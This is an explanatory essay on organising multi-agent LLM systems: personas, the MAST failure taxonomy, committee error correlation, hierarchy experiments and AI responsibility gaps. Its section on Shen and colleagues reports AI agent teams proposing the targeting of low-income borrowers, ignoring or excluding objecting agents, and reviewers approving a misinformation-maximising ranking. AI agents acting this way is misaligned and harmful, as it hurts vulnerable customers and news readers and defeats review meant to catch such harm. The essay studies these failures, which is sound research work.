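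Role prompts often begin with a persona, a short description of who the model is supposed to be, such as "You are an expert physicist". People expect the model to then answer as an expert would. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, using 162 personas, four families of models and 2,410 factual questions. On average, the models did no better with a persona than without one.

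*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on harder questions. It gave six models graduate-level multiple-choice questions in fields such as science and law. Expert personas generally made no significant difference to accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. Personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often lowered it. So the models responded to personas, but an expert persona could not give them knowledge they lacked.

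*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is slightly more favourable. Across nine models and 27 tasks, expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in the persona sometimes reduced performance by almost 30 percentage points. Designers who give agents a first name and a life story therefore risk making them perform worse. Such details make a human colleague easier to remember and have little effect on how well that person does arithmetic.

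A model may also keep to its persona less well as a conversation goes on. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) found this in seven models over more than 100 rounds of dialogue, especially when they also had a task to complete. Their answers became more like those the same models gave without a persona. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite movement, away from the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. Conversations about coding tended to keep models close to the assistant, while therapy-like and philosophical conversations drew them away from it. A persona's stability therefore seems to depend on the kind of conversation as well as its length.

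Fading affects the requested components of a role but not the enforced ones. After 100 rounds, the refunds agent may have stopped sounding like a clerk, or stopped asking whether the goods are faulty, but the payment software will still reject a payment of £51. A human clerk, by contrast, usually knows her role better after a hundred customers, because colleagues have corrected her.

These experiments don't show that dividing work between agents is useless. They tested the effect of what a model is told about itself, but a specialist agent may also have its own tools, a shorter input and a narrower task. An engineer could separate these effects by running the same team twice with identical tools, information and tasks, but removing the job titles and descriptions of expertise in the second run. If the results are equally good, any benefit comes from the division of work rather than the personas.

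### Four problems of organising

Puranam and colleagues help to explain why a division of work can matter when the titles do not. They define an organisation as a system of several agents with identifiable boundaries and a goal to which the agents' efforts should contribute. Any such system, they argue, has to solve four problems:

- Task division means breaking the goal into tasks.
- Task allocation means matching tasks to agents.
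- Reward provision means giving agents a reason to do their tasks.
- Information provision means giving agents what they need to know to do the tasks and to fit in with one another.

Formal roles are only one way to solve the second problem, allocating tasks. In an ordinary firm, someone with authority defines a role and recruits a person to fill it. Wikipedia and the Linux operating system rely largely on volunteers who choose what to work on. An AI system can do something similar by letting agents take the next item from a shared list. The need to allocate tasks is universal, but it is not a reason to give every agent a job title.

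Puranam and colleagues distinguish two ways an organisation can handle information. It can reduce the need for communication through plans, schedules and standards that everyone follows, or it can improve communication, for example through meetings. A multi-agent system with fixed stages takes the first approach, and one whose agents discuss the work takes the second.

The INSEAD working paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* also bases its case for applying organisational concepts to AI systems on universal problems taken from a century of organisation science. As evidence, it reports that the failures in an existing catalogue of 1,642 recorded runs fit these problems almost perfectly. INSEAD's public abstract doesn't name the catalogue or the problems, but the number of runs matches that in MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy.

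### How multi-agent systems fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents MAST, a scheme that sorts failures into 14 types in three categories. Cemri and colleagues derived the types by reading 150 traces, the complete records of what agents wrote and did during a task. They counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve what the task required. They then applied MAST to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT, ChatDev and Magentic-One.

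Three annotators independently labelled 15 of the traces to check that the types were clear. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but 15 traces is a small sample. A language model did the labelling at scale, so the shares below depend on how accurate its labels are.

| Category | Type of failure | Share of failures |
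|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeats a step | 15.7% |
| | Does not know when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeys the role specification | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acts differently from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
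| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| Checking the work | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checks incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stops too early | 6.2% |

Role disobedience is one of the rarest types of failure. In one example from ChatDev, an agent titled chief product officer takes decisions that belong to the chief executive. The low share could mean that models are good at staying in role, or that many roles are too vague to disobey. An agent whose whole role is "You are a helpful coder" can hardly overstep it. The traces come from models of 2024 and 2025, and newer models may fail in different proportions.

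The more common failures of AI agents would be unusual in a human team. People sometimes repeat work, but a clerk who had just found an order would rarely look it up four more times, and she would know that her task was over when the customer left. Job descriptions leave out most of what she knows about when to stop, so a designer of AI agents may have to write it down or build it into the software.

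### From shared problems to shared remedies

MAST's failures fit easily into the four problems, but the categories are so broad that almost any failure of a group would fit. An agent that oversteps its role belongs under task allocation, and one that fails to ask for clarification belongs under information provision. Puranam and colleagues count a problem as solved whenever an organisation has some arrangement for it, however poor. People Matters' *The power of self-selection* applies the four problems to everything "from an ant colony to an IBM", although nobody would manage those two by the same methods.

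MAST, a catalogue of AI failures, is narrower than the four problems and does not fit every kind of AI system. It came from systems with a shared coordinator and workspace, while *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that serve different principals and keep their information private. Three of MAST's failure types, including step repetition, do not arise there in their original form. Some new failures have no counterpart in MAST, such as when one agent has a capability that nobody discovers, but this example fits easily under task allocation, one of the four problems. If the four problems can also cover failures that MAST missed, their good fit with MAST is weak evidence of anything more than how broadly they are defined.

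MAST's own categories can also be stretched, and two people can evidently use the same one to mean different things. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three failures by groups of agents that were estimating probabilities. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, and in another, later agents trusted evidence that earlier ones had not properly established. Both fit clearly into MAST, but the third failure, in which the agents settled on a figure near the middle, matches no single type. The paper places it closest to the type that MAST labels as withholding information, but describes that type as agents interpreting the same target differently.

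The same problem can also need different remedies in people and AI systems. Suppose the refunds agent concludes that a customer is owed nothing but pays him anyway. If a human clerk did this, a manager might suspect that she wanted to avoid an argument, and might offer her an incentive to refuse. The failure would then be one of reward provision. The agent's error may instead come from a badly designed payment tool or the model's own inconsistency, and a bonus would fix neither.

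Of the four universal problems, reward provision is the least certain to apply to AI agents. Puranam and colleagues derive the four from two assumptions about people, that they can process only limited information and that they need compensation for their efforts. In their account, an organisation must offer inducements only if its members need motivating. The first assumption holds for AI agents, but the second is doubtful because they have neither wages nor an outside option.

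The INSEAD paper's abstract describes the problems as universal but concedes that feasible solutions depend on the agents' properties and the conditions they work in, and "remain to be discovered". Xian and colleagues accept a similar limit by recommending "machine-compatible" principles. They define an organisational principle as any procedure that coordinates work and processes information, a definition broad enough to include a loop that stops a program after ten rounds. Within these limits, the case for transfer is good. A designer who works through the four problems is less likely to forget one, and organisation research offers remedies worth trying.

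An early version of the MAST study tried two organisational remedies on ChatDev. The first rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it. On a small set of programming tasks, this raised the success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%. The second changed the structure so that work went back for revision until the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that every review was satisfied, up to a maximum number of rounds. This raised the success rate to 40.6%. Both are familiar management practices, and the second, which did not rely on wording alone, worked better. But on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems that ChatDev already handled well, the score rose only from 89.6% to 90.3% with the first change and 91.5% with the second.

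## Hierarchies, committees and separate reviewers made of AI agents

The more successful change to ChatDev copied a familiar form of organisation, in which a senior member has to approve the work. If such forms had the same effects among AI agents as among people, designers could use decades of research on companies to predict how a system will perform. Researchers have tested this by organising AI agents in these ways and measuring the results.

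Whether an organisational form is likely to work for AI agents depends on why it works among people. Hierarchies help partly for reasons unrelated to people. Waites retells Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One assembles each watch in a single sequence and has to start again after every interruption. The other builds stable units of ten parts and then joins them, so he loses little work when interrupted and is about 4,000 times faster. AI agents should benefit in the same way from splitting a task into stable parts. But a human hierarchy also depends on staff accepting the manager's authority.

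A committee pools the judgement of people who know different things, so some of their mistakes cancel out. A separate reviewer catches mistakes because she did not make them and may suffer if she lets them through. AI agents can be given the same roles without meeting any of these conditions.

### Seven forms in a simulation

Liu used a simulation to compare seven forms of organisation on 8,000 artificial tasks. Each task was a set of values for seven features, such as how easily the task can be split up, how strongly its parts depend on one another and how easily the result can be checked. The simulation used these values to calculate a quality score, a chance of success and a cost for each form, without any language model attempting the tasks.

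Three of the seven forms imitate human organisations: a pipeline of specialists who work in a fixed order, a manager who splits up the work and combines the results, and a committee that debates in ordinary prose. In the market form, agents take on parts of the job through structured contracts. In the blackboard form, they read and write a shared record of tasks and evidence. The structure of the adaptive form varies with the task, and the last form is a single agent working alone.

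Liu's main measure is

efficiency = quality × chance of success / (1 + λ × cost),

where λ sets how heavily cost counts. The cost covers computing, checking and management as well as the contextual transaction cost of handoffs between agents. An excellent answer can therefore score badly if the agents exchanged a great deal of text to reach it.

| Form | Quality | Chance of success | Efficiency | Efficiency compared with a single agent |
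|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 57.8 | 63.9% | 24.2 | +11.4 |
| Blackboard | 55.6 | 59.4% | 20.4 | +7.6 |
| Market | 47.2 | 45.8% | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Single agent | 43.8 | 39.4% | 12.8 | |
| Pipeline | 37.7 | 33.8% | 8.5 | −4.3 |
| Manager | 32.4 | 28.3% | 4.9 | −7.9 |
| Committee | 1.7 | 15.2% | 0.1 | −12.7 |

All three human-like forms of organisation did worse than a single agent. Liu's explanation is that a hierarchy saves attention in a company because staff know their roles and are accountable for them, whereas among AI agents it may only make each agent in turn summarise the work and lose some of it.

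The explanation is plausible, but Liu's simulation is weak evidence for it. He specified that tasks with ambiguous or closely connected parts have higher contextual transaction costs, and higher costs lower efficiency by definition. The 91% fall in efficiency that he reports between the quarter of cases with the lowest contextual cost and the quarter with the highest therefore largely reflects his own assumptions.

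The committee's quality score of 1.7 is implausibly low as a forecast. Waites cites experiments by Du and colleagues in 2023 in which debate between language models raised accuracy by 8% to more than 30%. Sometimes the group reached the right answer even though every model began with a wrong one. The adaptive form, by contrast, has an unrealistic advantage because it chooses a structure from the task's exact features, which a real coordinator would have to guess.

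### The same comparison with real models

Liu also ran real language models on software repair, questions about long documents, legal review and literature synthesis. He used three small commercial models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and two open-source ones.

| Form | Commercial: quality | Commercial: successes | Commercial: efficiency | Open-source: quality | Open-source: successes | Open-source: efficiency |
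|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 92.0 | 12 of 12 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 4 of 8 | 41.0 |
| Pipeline | 89.0 | 10 of 12 | 39.9 | 76.2 | 5 of 8 | 29.1 |
| Blackboard | 94.1 | 12 of 12 | 45.1 | 72.5 | 5 of 8 | 26.4 |
| Adaptive | 92.6 | 12 of 12 | 53.6 | 75.9 | 5 of 8 | 32.4 |

The single agent was the most efficient in both groups, although the adaptive and blackboard forms had easily beaten it in the simulation. Liu concludes that a small, low-risk task that a strong model can handle may not need a team, and that more organisation can be worth the overhead when the work is risky or needs independent checking.

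These samples are tiny. Three models each attempting one task of each kind would produce the twelve runs per form, and the open-source agents working alone differed from every kind of team by only one success. Among the open-source models, the pipeline, a human-like form, had the highest quality. Liu did not run the manager or the committee with real models, so his worst results for human forms come only from the simulation.

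### Why a committee of copies adds little

A better argument against committees of identical agents comes from statistics. Suppose that *n* judges each estimate the same quantity, such as the cost of a building project. Each estimate is right on average but has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. The average of the estimates then has an error variance of

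σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.8 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25. Two judges whose errors correlate at only 0.2 count as about 1.7, which is more than any number of judges correlated at 0.8 can reach.

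Majority votes behave similarly. Suppose each of five judges is wrong in 20% of cases. If they err independently, their majority is wrong in about 6% of cases. Now suppose that in 80% of cases all five give the same answer for the same reason, and that answer is wrong 20% of the time, while in the remaining cases they err independently. The correlation between their errors is then 0.8, and the majority is wrong in about 17% of cases, compared with 20% for a single judge.

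Liu calls the appearance of deliberation without independent judgement "pseudo-diversity". He suggests that five agents with the same model, prompt and sources may be less diverse than two with different models and evidence. A LessWrong post, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, reports that agents generally took the same actions in the same situations, so if one would do something harmful, the others would too. According to the post, this will probably matter somewhat less in the real world, where different organisations will run different models on different information.

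The 0.8 figure is illustrative. An engineer can measure *r* for her own panel by giving it cases with known answers and checking how often the agents make the same mistakes. Human committees also make correlated errors, since their members may have trained at the same schools and read the same briefing, so the difference between people and AI agents is one of degree.

The formula covers only averaging, not discussion. In a debate, one agent may notice a mistake and convince the others, which could explain the gains that Du and colleagues found. The agents may also all adopt the same bad argument. The formula also assumes that estimates are right on average. If the judges share a bias, for example because they all learned from the same outdated price list, averaging does not remove it.

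### Hierarchy and diversity

The effects of hierarchy are harder to derive from theory, and experiments have produced conflicting results. *Managing the Machine*, a set of Wharton School slides by Tambe, Gao and colleagues, makes the most serious use of organisation theory for prediction. It predicts that hierarchy will help with complex work but harm creative work and judgements about which scientific discoveries have commercial promise.

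To test this, the Wharton group gave teams of agents problems from LiveBench, a public set of tests for language models. Any member of a flat team could declare that the team had reached a consensus, but only the leader of a hierarchical team could do so. Some teams mixed different models or different styles of reasoning. The results were in the predicted direction for all three predictions, and diversity helped on both creative and complex tasks. The slides give no effect sizes, so the differences could be large, or small enough to be due to chance. This weakens what would otherwise be impressive support for applying organisation theory to AI agents. The models, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are also old.

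*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) found that flat teams beat hierarchical ones on reasoning tasks and that diversity often reduced accuracy. Adding a different model to a team may make the agents' errors less correlated, but if the new model is weaker, it also adds more errors. Diversity helps only when the lower correlation outweighs the added errors, so the result need not contradict the Wharton slides or the formula.

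The shape of a hierarchy may matter as well as its presence. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compares trees of managers and workers designed by people, by a language model supervised by a critic, and by a language model without a critic. The human-designed trees were the most compact and balanced, and those teams performed best. The trees designed with a critic came next, and those designed without one were deeper, more uneven and least effective. This fits the idea that every extra layer reduces performance somewhat. But the human designers may also have been better at other things, such as matching tasks to workers, so shape is not the only possible cause.

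Part of the disagreement comes from the word "hierarchy", which can mean dividing a task into nested parts, as Simon's watchmaker did, or giving one agent the final decision. A study may change both together. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, between flat and hierarchical teams that differ in one link. In the flat team the manager may only comment on the work, while in the hierarchical team the worker is obliged to follow the manager's directive. The paper points out that earlier research on software agents did not have to ask how an agent responds to authority. With language models this response can vary, so the effect of an authority link may differ from one model to the next.

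### Teams that behave worse than one agent

Most of these experiments measured how well a team does its task. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a team also keeps to the ethical standards that the same model follows when working alone.

The researchers built 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics. Ten are based on cases in which a US federal agency took action over misconduct. In these, a client asks a consultancy made up of AI agents for a proposal. One client, a bank, wants to make its lending 25% more profitable and mentions that poorer customers who keep refinancing their loans bring in the most revenue. The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns email one another, and a communication director writes the final proposal. In the other two tasks, a project manager and several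 coding agents write a program. One program recommends news articles, and the other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

Shen and colleagues compared each team with a single agent running the same model. In the consultancy tasks, they also gave the single agent the list of roles and told it to simulate a discussion among those roles, which makes it less likely that role-playing explains the results. Language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for how well it followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Shen and colleagues call the second grade an ethics score, but do not claim it measures ethics in general.

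In the consultancy tasks with Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics but lower on business value. Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal receives the highest ethics score. When Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals, single agents still scored 2.27 points higher on ethics, a very large effect (d = 1.59).

In one run of the bank task, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested a programme to improve customers' financial health. It scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. A team of agents proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes, offering them automatic refinancing and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators. The team scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

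To check the language models' grades, people rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 on average and teams 0.38, while the language models had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Both therefore favoured single agents, but the standardised difference was about half as large in the human ratings (d = 0.87 against 1.74). The raters were paid members of the public, not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so it is unknown how often two raters would have agreed. The two software tasks don't need such ratings because one can run the program and count its errors, such as missed sepsis cases.

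The gap varied greatly between the five models:

| Model | Single agents compared with teams |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Large ethics gap in favour of single agents |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Similarly large gap |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost no gap in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but a gap in the news task |
| GPT-4.1 | No gap, because single agents also had low ethics scores |
| GPT-5-mini | No ethics gap, and teams did worse on business goals because agents often failed to send or format emails correctly |

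In the consultancy tasks, the average gap between single agents and teams shrank from 0.483 with Opus 4.1 to 0.045 with Opus 4.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic added training for this kind of work, but they did not test that explanation. In the news task, both the single agent and the team became more ethical with the newer model, but the gap between them remained.

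The structure of the team mattered much less. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, in hierarchical, hub-and-spoke, flat and random arrangements. Hierarchies and hubs slightly lowered both the business and the ethics scores, but the share of agents prompted to ignore ethics had a clearer effect. So someone trying to predict whether such a team will propose something harmful should look at its model and prompts before its structure.

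### How the ethical concerns got lost

Shen and colleagues read the teams' messages and found several causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches and financial projections, did them without considering the whole request. Some agents did raise ethical concerns, but others often ignored their emails, and some teams left the objectors out of later conversations. Agents also tended to accommodate one another. When one suggested an unethical strategy, others added a caveat, whereas a single agent would have changed the plan. These findings come from reading transcripts rather than from experiments that changed one cause at a time, so they don't establish how much each cause contributed.

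In the news task, the client wanted misinformation to make up less than 5% of the 50 recommended articles. One team's documentation relaxed this to less than 20%. A different agent wrote the ranking code, which placed articles higher the more they looked like misinformation. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent on the same task. The ranking rule contradicts the team's documentation and looks more like a mistake than a decision to trade accuracy for views. The ethics score in the software tasks may therefore partly measure poor coordination that happens to cause harm.

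These coding agents each had to get a colleague's approval for their work, but the reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve. In another run of the news task, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Shen and colleagues report experiments in which simple kinds of review failed to close the ethics gap, but they give no data on them, so it is unclear what sort of review failed or by how much. They leave monitoring agents and organisation-wide constraints to future work.

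Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* states that a group can lack safety properties that all its members have. Opus 4.1 is a good example, but the much smaller gaps with Opus 4.5 suggest that the loss is not inevitable.

### Separating the writer from the checkers

Waites had more success with review in a system that writes documents, though his evidence is weaker. An agent called the Composer drafts a text from a set of sources. The Corroborator checks the draft's claims against the sources and returns the draft if it finds unsupported ones. The Critic then judges whether the argument is complete and clear. The software gives the Critic no function for opening the sources. The reasoning is that a reader who knows the evidence exists may overlook that the draft never explains it.

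Across 474 small writing tasks, the Corroborator classed 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Successful tasks took 4.3 rounds on average, and their quality scores rose by 79% between the first draft and the last. On one assignment that was impossible to complete honestly with the material available, the system moved over five rounds from inventing content to refusing and proposing alternatives, without being told to.

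Waites presents these results as observations from a working system, not as a controlled experiment. The 79% is therefore weak evidence that separate roles help, since a single agent that revised its own work four times might have improved just as much. The scores are also almost certain to rise, because a task ends successfully only when the Critic's score passes a threshold, typically 85. The 52% is the Corroborator's own count and, without an independent check, could include many false alarms.

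All the agents came from one family of models, Claude 4.5, so their errors may be highly correlated. The separation could still help, since the two checkers look for different faults with different information, but the data do not show whether it does. Another, unusual weakness is that the system wrote most of the paper about itself. Waites, who discloses this at the beginning, directed the system, checked its output and lightly edited the final draft.

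A useful experiment would run the same writing tasks in three ways: with one agent revising its own drafts, with two checkers that both see the sources, and with Waites's arrangement. Graders would not know which version produced which text. If the Critic does better without the sources, that would support Waites's case for dividing information.

Shen and colleagues studied a different arrangement from Waites, so their seemingly opposite conclusions about dividing up work may not conflict. In the consultancy, the agents that objected had no power to stop the proposal, and the others could stop writing to them. In Waites's system, a draft cannot reach the Critic until the Corroborator accepts it. Both systems can be described as "specialised", but that word doesn't capture what is probably the most important difference between them, which is whether an agent that objects can stop the work.

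### What "diffusion of responsibility" and "separation of duties" add

Social psychologists use "diffusion of responsibility" for the tendency of people in a group to do less about a problem because each feels that the duty is shared. The term may not fit the bank proposal, in which many agents took part and none prevented the harm, because the agent that made the financial projections may never have considered the rest of the request. If so, it is enough to describe which agent saw which information, and the psychological term would imply a feeling of shared duty for which there is no evidence.

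The two explanations make different predictions. An engineer could send the bank's full request and every objection to all the agents. If their proposals became as ethical as a single agent's, missing information was the problem. She could also keep the information the same and change only how many colleagues the agents are told will check the work. An agent that checked less carefully when it expected five other reviewers would be behaving as the psychological concept predicts, whether or not it feels anything. The term is useful here because it suggests this second test, which a diagram of messages would not.

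Information alone does not fully explain what Shen and colleagues saw either. The coding agent approved a fellow agent's plan even though it knew enough to write a better method itself. A full explanation would also need to cover which agents can block a step and how readily the model goes along with a fellow agent's request.

"Separation of duties" is a rule in accounting and security that no one person should control every step of a sensitive process. If one employee approves invoices and another pays them, an employee who wants to steal needs the other's help, and both risk their jobs. If two copies of a language model do these jobs, fraud can succeed without collusion, because a fake invoice that gets past one copy may well get past the other.

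The rule that a step needs two approvals does carry over to AI agents, and software can enforce it more strictly than a company can. Separation of duties also brings in questions from auditing that an engineer might not think to ask, such as whether the checker can see the original documents and whether the agent under review can alter the records. But to estimate how many bad invoices will get through, the engineer needs to know how often both agents make the same mistake, which can't be inferred from the term "separation of duties".

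## Whether an AI system can bear responsibility

When a fake invoice gets past two AI agents, an engineer can usually find out which check failed. It is harder to say whether either agent could deserve blame for the loss, since even a person can cause an accident without deserving blame.

### One accident and four parties

Suppose a hotel has an AI agent that reads a sensor and decides how much chlorine to add to the swimming pool. One morning the sensor reads far too low, so the agent adds far too much chlorine and several guests suffer burns. The pool attendant, whose job is to keep the water safe, had tested it as usual an hour before the agent added the chlorine. The hotel's manager had received two warnings that the sensor was failing but had put off the repair to save money. The company that owns the hotel has to compensate the guests.

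The agent's action caused the burns, the attendant had the task of preventing them, the manager is to blame and the company is liable. Everyone can accept that the agent was "responsible" if the word means only that its action led to the burns, but in that sense the sensor was responsible too. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could ever be to blame, as the manager is.

### Knowledge, control and a grasp of reasons

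*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) gives three conditions for bearing responsibility. The first is moral agency, the ability to judge one's choices as right or wrong and to be guided by those judgements. The second is having the information needed to judge the choice, or reasonable access to it. The third is control over what one does. List treats the three as necessary and jointly sufficient, though he notes that philosophers debate the details, such as whether someone who had no alternative can still be responsible.

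A dog that steals a sausage pursues a goal but lacks moral agency. The attendant has moral agency but could not have known at eight what the pool agent would do at nine. The agent also lacked the necessary information, because it had only the false reading. One therefore does not need a theory of machine morality to conclude that it is not to blame for this accident.

The case is harder if the sensor works. Suppose the agent has a target for cutting cleaning costs, a high dose reduces scrubbing, and the agent keeps the dose high after guests message it about burning skin. The agent now has the information, and it may have control too. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), List argues that a system has free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as choosing between alternatives and controlling the resulting action, even if its program is not random or unpredictable.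 That leaves moral agency as the condition in doubt.

Moral agency may come in degrees, as it does in children, who are only partly responsible for what they do. *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006) describes robots with increasing degrees of moral agency. The simplest make choices that have moral weight only because of what is at stake, as a roll of the dice would. Next are robots with a built-in ethical system, and then robots that learn new ethical lessons. A full moral agent might also need self-awareness or the ability to feel pain. Asaro warns against treating robots as full moral agents too early, because people could then avoid responsibility for what they do through robots.

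### Can a company be to blame?

Philosophers had already extended moral responsibility to companies. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company has an internal decision structure, made up of its lines of authority and rules for what counts as a company decision. When a board approves a plan under those rules, the company acts for reasons of its own, which may differ from any director's.

List and Philip Pettit reach a similar conclusion by checking companies against the three conditions. A well-run company collects information and controls much of what its staff do. It may also have an ethics committee or a compliance department that judges whether a plan is permissible and can change the plan. These arrangements differ between companies, so List treats the question of which companies are fit to bear responsibility as an empirical one.

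Their main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it, but no court found any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. On List's view, people share responsibility for a company's act only if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation that produced it. What they did in those roles may have been only slightly wrong, even when the result was terrible. Blaming the company as well would make up the difference between the individuals' blame and the harm.

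For List, the company must itself meet the conditions for responsibility, so the shortfall alone does not prove that it is to blame. If an unforeseeable mix of pedestrians in a town centre leads to a stampede, people are hurt and nobody is at fault, but it would be silly to blame the crowd.

Critics of corporate responsibility think the blame belongs to the group's members. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) collect several of their arguments in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* Punishing a company hurts cleaners and shareholders who did nothing wrong, and may let the wrongdoers escape. John Hasnas grants that punishing a group makes its members watch one another, but objects that collective punishment is unjust even when it works. Pekka Mäkelä argues that members have too much control over groups for the groups themselves to bear responsibility.

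The first two criticisms are better arguments against punishing companies than against blaming them. Sending a thief to prison also hurts her children, but that doesn't make her innocent. Mäkelä, by contrast, argues that companies don't have enough control to deserve blame.

### The responsibility gap

The hotel's accident had an obvious culprit. Suppose instead that the sensor works, the manager has had no warnings, and the agent has learned how to dose the pool from months of records and has passed every test. On an unusually hot and crowded day, it adds a dangerous amount of chlorine for reasons its developer could not have foreseen.

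The manufacturer or operator of a machine is usually held responsible for what it does. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that neither can be morally responsible or liable for what a learning machine does if neither can predict it. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

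In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the problem of responsibility to autonomous weapons. Suppose an officer sends out a weapon that chooses its own targets, and it kills civilians. Blaming the officer would hold her responsible for something she did not control. Sparrow thought it was pointless to blame the weapon instead, because nobody can punish it. He concluded that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

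List adopts a more exact definition from Johannes Himmelreich. A responsibility gap exists when something that can act but cannot bear responsibility does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person would have been if they had done it. The last condition distinguishes the pool case from a flood. A human attendant who poured in that much chlorine would probably be to blame, but once the hotel replaced him with software, nobody was.

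Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are several responsibility gaps. Besides the lack of anyone to blame, people may be unable to explain what a system did, officials may be unable to answer to the public for it, and engineers may not see preventing harm as their duty. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Is the gap rare, harmless or easy to fill?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), a sceptical Peter Königs asks those who worry about such gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they would matter.

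Responsibility gaps are probably rarer than Matthias suggested. Someone who keeps a tiger cannot predict who it will bite, but she is responsible for choosing to keep it. A hotel that installs a system it knows to be unpredictable has made a similar choice. List also denies that unpredictability alone excuses the manufacturer or operator. If using the system was reckless, the people who decided to use it are to blame for the result. A gap arises only when the decision was reasonable and the harm happened anyway.

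Some apparent responsibility gaps are failures to find the person at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that responsibility becomes harder to trace as more people and machines share a task. Better records can help identify the person at fault, but only if there is one. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, which would record what a robot sensed and its internal state, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

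Bhargava and Velasquez think the idea of a shortfall is confused, because a bad event does not create a fixed amount of responsibility that someone must receive. If everyone at the hotel took reasonable care, it may be correct that nobody is to blame. The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between what theories of responsibility allow and what strong intuitions require, and one way to remove the mismatch is to give up the intuition.

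This reply is convincing for a single accident but less so for a policy. If every hotel replaces its attendants with agents, there will be fewer people to blame for burns, and the hotels may benefit even if none planned it. Pettit similarly argued that people might set up a company to do wrong without any of them being fully responsible. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that such people are to blame for setting up the company. That answer covers deliberate schemes, but not a hotel that buys the software just to save money.

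A gap in liability is much easier to fill than a gap in blame. A legislature can impose strict liability, which makes the owner or operator pay even if nobody was at fault. *Forms of Robot Liability* goes further and argues that the law could extend corporate responsibility, including criminal responsibility in countries that recognise it for companies, to harm caused by robots that a company controls and uses for its own benefit. Either rule would compensate the burned guests. They might still want someone to admit wronging them, but strict liability doesn't show that anyone did.

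### List's licensing proposal

List would prevent gaps by setting conditions before a system goes into use. His proposal can be put as five steps:

1. A regulator decides which settings are high-stakes. List's examples come from transport, medicine, finance and the military.
2. Anyone who wants to operate an autonomous AI system in one of these settings needs a licence.
3. To get it, the applicant must show that the system meets the three conditions for bearing responsibility, or that legal representatives have taken on full responsibility for what it does.
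4. Assets, financial guarantees or insurance may have to back this up, so that someone can pay fines and compensation.
5. If neither the system nor a representative can bear the responsibility, the regulator forbids the use.

He proposes much the same for powerful companies, which would have to show that they have procedures for making moral judgements and acting on them. In both cases, the aim is to stop anyone from escaping the consequences of a risky decision by saying that "the algorithm did it".

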